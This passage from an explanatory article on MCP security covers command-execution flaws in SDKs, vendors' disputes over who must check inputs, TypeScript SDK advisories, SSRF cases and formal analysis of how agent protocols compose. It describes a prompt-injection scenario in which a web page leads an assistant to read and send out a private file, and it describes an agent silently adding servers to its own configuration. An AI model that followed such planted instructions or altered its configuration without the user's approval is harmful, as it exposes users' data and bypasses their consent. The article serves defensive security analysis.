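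OX Security estimates the reach at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are a poor guide to how many people were in danger, because downloads overstate the number of users and an application that uses the SDK is exposed only if outsiders can influence the command. The company's list of ten affected products is better evidence. Three of the ten had a fix when OX Security published the list. All ten flaws were in products built on MCP, such as LiteLLM, and none was registered against an SDK.

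According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the design. It said the way the SDKs start servers was a secure default and developers were responsible for checking their inputs. Anthropic's position mattered because it employs both of MCP's lead maintainers, who can veto any change. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* adds that after the first report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with this kind of connection.

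Other security companies accepted the finding but disputed the headline. ARMO calls the research real but objects that many other programs on a developer's machine also run commands from configuration files. Cantina calls the problem architectural and quotes MCP's specification, under which "the client launches the MCP server as a subprocess". The SDKs therefore follow the specification, and an independent implementation would do the same, so this is not a conformance gap.

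The design has changed little since. The July revision's changelog lists no changes to how clients start local servers. The project's security policy says the SDKs don't protect a client and its local server from each other, since both may run with the same privileges.

### What users had to approve

OX Security also compared the coding tools Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It considers all five vulnerable, but only the attack on Windsurf needed no action from the user. Windsurf's agent could change the list of local servers without showing the user the change, and the new command then ran at once. Cursor's makers replied that their users have to accept such a change first. OX Security's summary lists both Cursor and Windsurf as open to attack without a click, but its more specific answer elsewhere on the page and Cursor's reply suggest that listing Cursor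 is a mistake.

The comparison covers approval of new servers but not whether a host prompts the user before each tool call, which happens more often. A user might get a careful warning when installing a payment server but none when the agent uses it.

MCP already had a rule about installation. The proposal behind it, published by Model Context Protocol, notes that Visual Studio Code and Cursor had introduced consent dialogs on their own, and warns that other developers might unknowingly create unsafe installation procedures. Clients that offer one-click installation must now show the whole command, warn that it runs code on the user's machine, and wait for approval. The rule only recommends running the server in a sandbox, which limits what the server can reach. An agent that edits a configuration file by itself isn't obviously offering "one-click" installation, so Windsurf's developers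 could argue that the rule didn't apply to them.

### Whose job it was to check

Several companies placed the responsibility on someone else. In the replies that flyingpenguin collected, LangChain assigned it to "the application author". LangChain's framework passes commands on to the official SDK. FastMCP, another framework, cited the specification, and Cursor relied on the user's click.

The application's developer is in the best position to check commands, because an SDK receives only a command's text. Unlike the application, it can't distinguish text a programmer wrote from text a stranger just entered in a web form. A hosted website usually has no reason to let its customers start local programs, so it can refuse those requests. One platform in the study offered only remote connections on its settings page, a restriction no SDK could detect, but its servers still accepted local connections.

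Still, if at least ten teams make the same mistake with the same function, its design is probably partly at fault. A programmer who wants to connect to a server may not realise that the function will run whatever it receives. OX Security suggested that developers could restrict users to a predefined list of permitted commands. Alternatively, it proposed that the SDK could require developers to set an option named `allow_unsafe_command_execution` before it accepted arbitrary commands.

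A list of permitted commands works if it contains complete commands, but is much weaker if it contains only program names. Flowise, a tool for building agents, had allowed only a few programs and removed suspicious characters from their inputs, but OX Security got around this because one of the permitted programs could start others. Many local servers start through general-purpose programs of that kind. The makers of desktop hosts can't list every complete command in advance, because the hosts exist partly to let people add servers the hosts' makers have never heard of.

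The second proposal seems better for an SDK. With the option, every developer would learn of the danger when they took it on, including the many who never read a security policy. The option wouldn't make a bad command safe, and existing programs would need a small edit. OX Security's claim that a change in the SDKs would instantly protect everyone goes too far, because old versions stay in use. But its alternative was slow, requiring more than 30 separate disclosures, and the maintainers of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool, took 66 days to acknowledge theirs.

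### When one repair reaches everyone

Shared code spreads both flaws and repairs. If 1,000 servers use one library and somebody finds a flaw in it, all 1,000 are exposed, but one report and one new release can fix them. If 800 update promptly, 200 remain at risk. If 1,000 teams instead write their own servers and a fifth of them make the same mistake, 200 servers are also exposed, but somebody has to find each one and persuade its owner to repair it. Shared code is therefore safer in the long run if most people update, but more dangerous in the short term if an attacker finds the flaw before anyone reports it.

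The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports a flaw that the Python team fixed that September in two releases, one for each major version. Under MCP's disclosure process, the maintainers who receive a report also assess whether the same issue affects the other SDKs, so a report about one SDK can help protect people who use other languages.

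A fix to an SDK doesn't protect a server's users if nobody releases a new version of the server. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes agents that install abandoned servers because those servers appeared in their training data.

### Five flaws in the TypeScript SDK

On 20 October 2026 the TypeScript SDK's maintainers published five security advisories with fixed versions. All five concern HTTP connections, so people who use only local servers were unaffected. *MCP-SDK* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, explains what each fix requires.

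| Flaw | Severity | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| One client can receive another's reply | High | Stops the leak, but affected servers fail until developers change their code |
| A server accepts tokens issued for other services | Medium | Adds a check that developers have to turn on |
| One request can use up a server's memory | High | Adds a limit that developers have to set |
| A client forwards private data when a server redirects it to another site | Medium | Fixes it |
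| Experimental tasks aren't tied to the session that created them | High | Fixes it |

The first flaw arose because MCP matches replies to requests by number. The SDK's clients number their requests from zero, so two clients will normally both send a request numbered 0. If a developer created one server object at start-up and shared it among all clients, the SDK could send one client's reply to another. The specification never recommended sharing, but the official instructions for four companion packages showed this arrangement, and anyone who copied the example probably copied the flaw.

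The updated SDK prevents clients from sharing the object. This stops the leak, but it also breaks the server, so the developer can't overlook the problem. Because the server breaks, KIberblick is right in one sense to count this among three flaws that an update alone doesn't solve. The SDK's maintainers were willing to break existing programs to enforce a safety property, so the fact that OX Security's proposed option would also break programs is a weaker reason to dismiss it.

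The new check for the token flaw, however, is off by default, even though MCP's rules say a server MUST NOT accept tokens that weren't issued for it. To use the check, a developer has to set in the SDK which service the tokens should be issued for and change the function that reads them. Making only the first change locks everyone out. The maintainers probably left the check off because turning it on would have locked out the users of every existing server in the same way. A developer who only installs the update is therefore still violating the requirement.

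The leak between clients had also happened before. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) records a similar flaw in the SDK's first major version, which the maintainers fixed in February. The flaw then appeared in the second version's packages, while the repaired first version stayed safe. Presumably the programmers had not carried the protection over when they rewrote the library. A fix in a shared library can be lost in a rewrite unless the maintainers also keep a test that fails if the flaw returns.

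The February flaw in shared code also affected users of a separate package, `mcp-handler`. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) explains that the package's own code wasn't at fault, but its older versions allowed the vulnerable SDK. This warning is dated eight weeks after the original one.

### The same mistake in five organisations

Separately written code can still contain the same mistakes. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on five flaws that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found in software from Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French state agency and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

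The flaw is called server-side request forgery. A server offers a tool that fetches something from an address, and the agent supplies all or part of that address. If the server doesn't check where the address leads, anyone who can influence the agent can make the server contact systems inside the organisation's network that an outsider couldn't reach directly.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. The five cases fit the prediction. Google's flaw was in its own program for connecting agents to databases, which followed redirects too freely and didn't check the IP addresses it contacted. JPMorgan had copied its server from an Amazon project, but the flaw came from JPMorgan's changes. The original never fetched an address that the caller supplied. JPMorgan's version had two tools for fetching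 content, and only one of them checked the website against a list of permitted ones before fetching it.

It is less clear that MCP caused the problem. Request forgery is an old fault in web software, and any program that fetches URLs for other people can have it. Five confirmed cases don't show how common it is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it and the report omits how many servers he examined. Forkast cites a scan by BlueRock Security that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers potentially vulnerable. Many of those servers may be safe in practice, and the figure would be more informative alongside a comparable one for ordinary web services.

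MCP may still make this mistake easier to make. A programmer who builds a website expects hostile input, but may think of an agent as a colleague's assistant and forget that a web page can influence what the agent asks for. The official guidance discusses request forgery at length for clients and login services, but not for tools that fetch addresses, so server developers have only the general rule to validate all inputs.

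An SDK could offer a function for fetching web pages that refuses internal addresses by default. That would have helped in several of these cases, but some servers exist to reach internal systems, and only their owners know which of those systems an agent may contact.

### Failures between protocols

Some safety properties fail even when each program does its own job correctly. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise a web page. The assistant has one MCP server that fetches pages and another that reads files on her computer. The page contains hidden instructions to read a private file and send its contents to a stranger through the first server, and the model follows them. Each call is valid and neither server is faulty, but the system lacks a rule that text from the web must not authorise the agent to read a file and send it out.

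Mohiuddin's May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), describes attacks that begin in one protocol and gain powers through another. It attributes these attacks to security models that assume each protocol operates alone. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea more systematically on five protocols. As in *AgentRFC*, a program searched formal models of the protocols for sequences of events that break a security property. To study combinations, Zheng and colleagues joined two models with a bridge representing the program that carries text and permissions from one protocol to the other. The search covered sequences of up to 12 operations.

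| Combination | Properties checked | Properties that failed |
|---|---|---|
| MCP with A2A | 9 | 7 |
| MCP with MCP | 7 | 5 |
| MCP with Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors | 6 | 4 |
| A2A with ACP | 5 | 3 |
| MCP with ACP | 4 | 3 |
| ANP with MCP | 4 | 3 |
| ANP with A2A | 4 | 3 |
| A2A with A2A | 4 | 2 |

Thirty of the 43 properties failed. In one sequence, text from an MCP tool influenced the program that coordinates a group of A2A agents, and an agent ended up with more authority than it was originally given. Neither protocol's records covered the whole sequence. Identity checks didn't solve the problem in the two combinations with ANP, the protocol with the strongest checks, because an agent with a proven identity can still pass on harmful text.

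Zheng and colleagues chose the properties themselves and don't present the 70% failure rate as an estimate of how many real systems are unsafe. Twelve of the 43 properties were controls that a bridge should satisfy as long as it stays within its permissions. If all twelve held, then 30 of the other 31 failed. That would mean that these protocols have almost no protections at the boundary, and the result would be little help in telling which combinations are worse than others. The team tested real software for only two of the eight combinations, MCP with itself and MCP with Agent Client Protocol. The other six results come from models alone. The MCP tests used the November 2025 revision and an SDK that the maintainers have since replaced.

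For four of the protocols, Zheng and colleagues recorded who was supposed to enforce each security control and whether the SDK enforced it. They found 32 gaps, including 18 where the specification assigned responsibility for a control but the SDK had no mechanism for it. None of the protocols made anyone responsible for securing the bridge.

A host can have a mechanism that the SDK lacks. In Ana's case, the host is the obvious place for the missing rule because it is the only component that handles both the web page and the file. Once the model has read something from the web, the host could ask Ana before any call that sends data out. The host needs a way to identify the tools that send data out. Annotations could provide this, but the host must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so its makers or Ana's company would have to classify the tools themselves.
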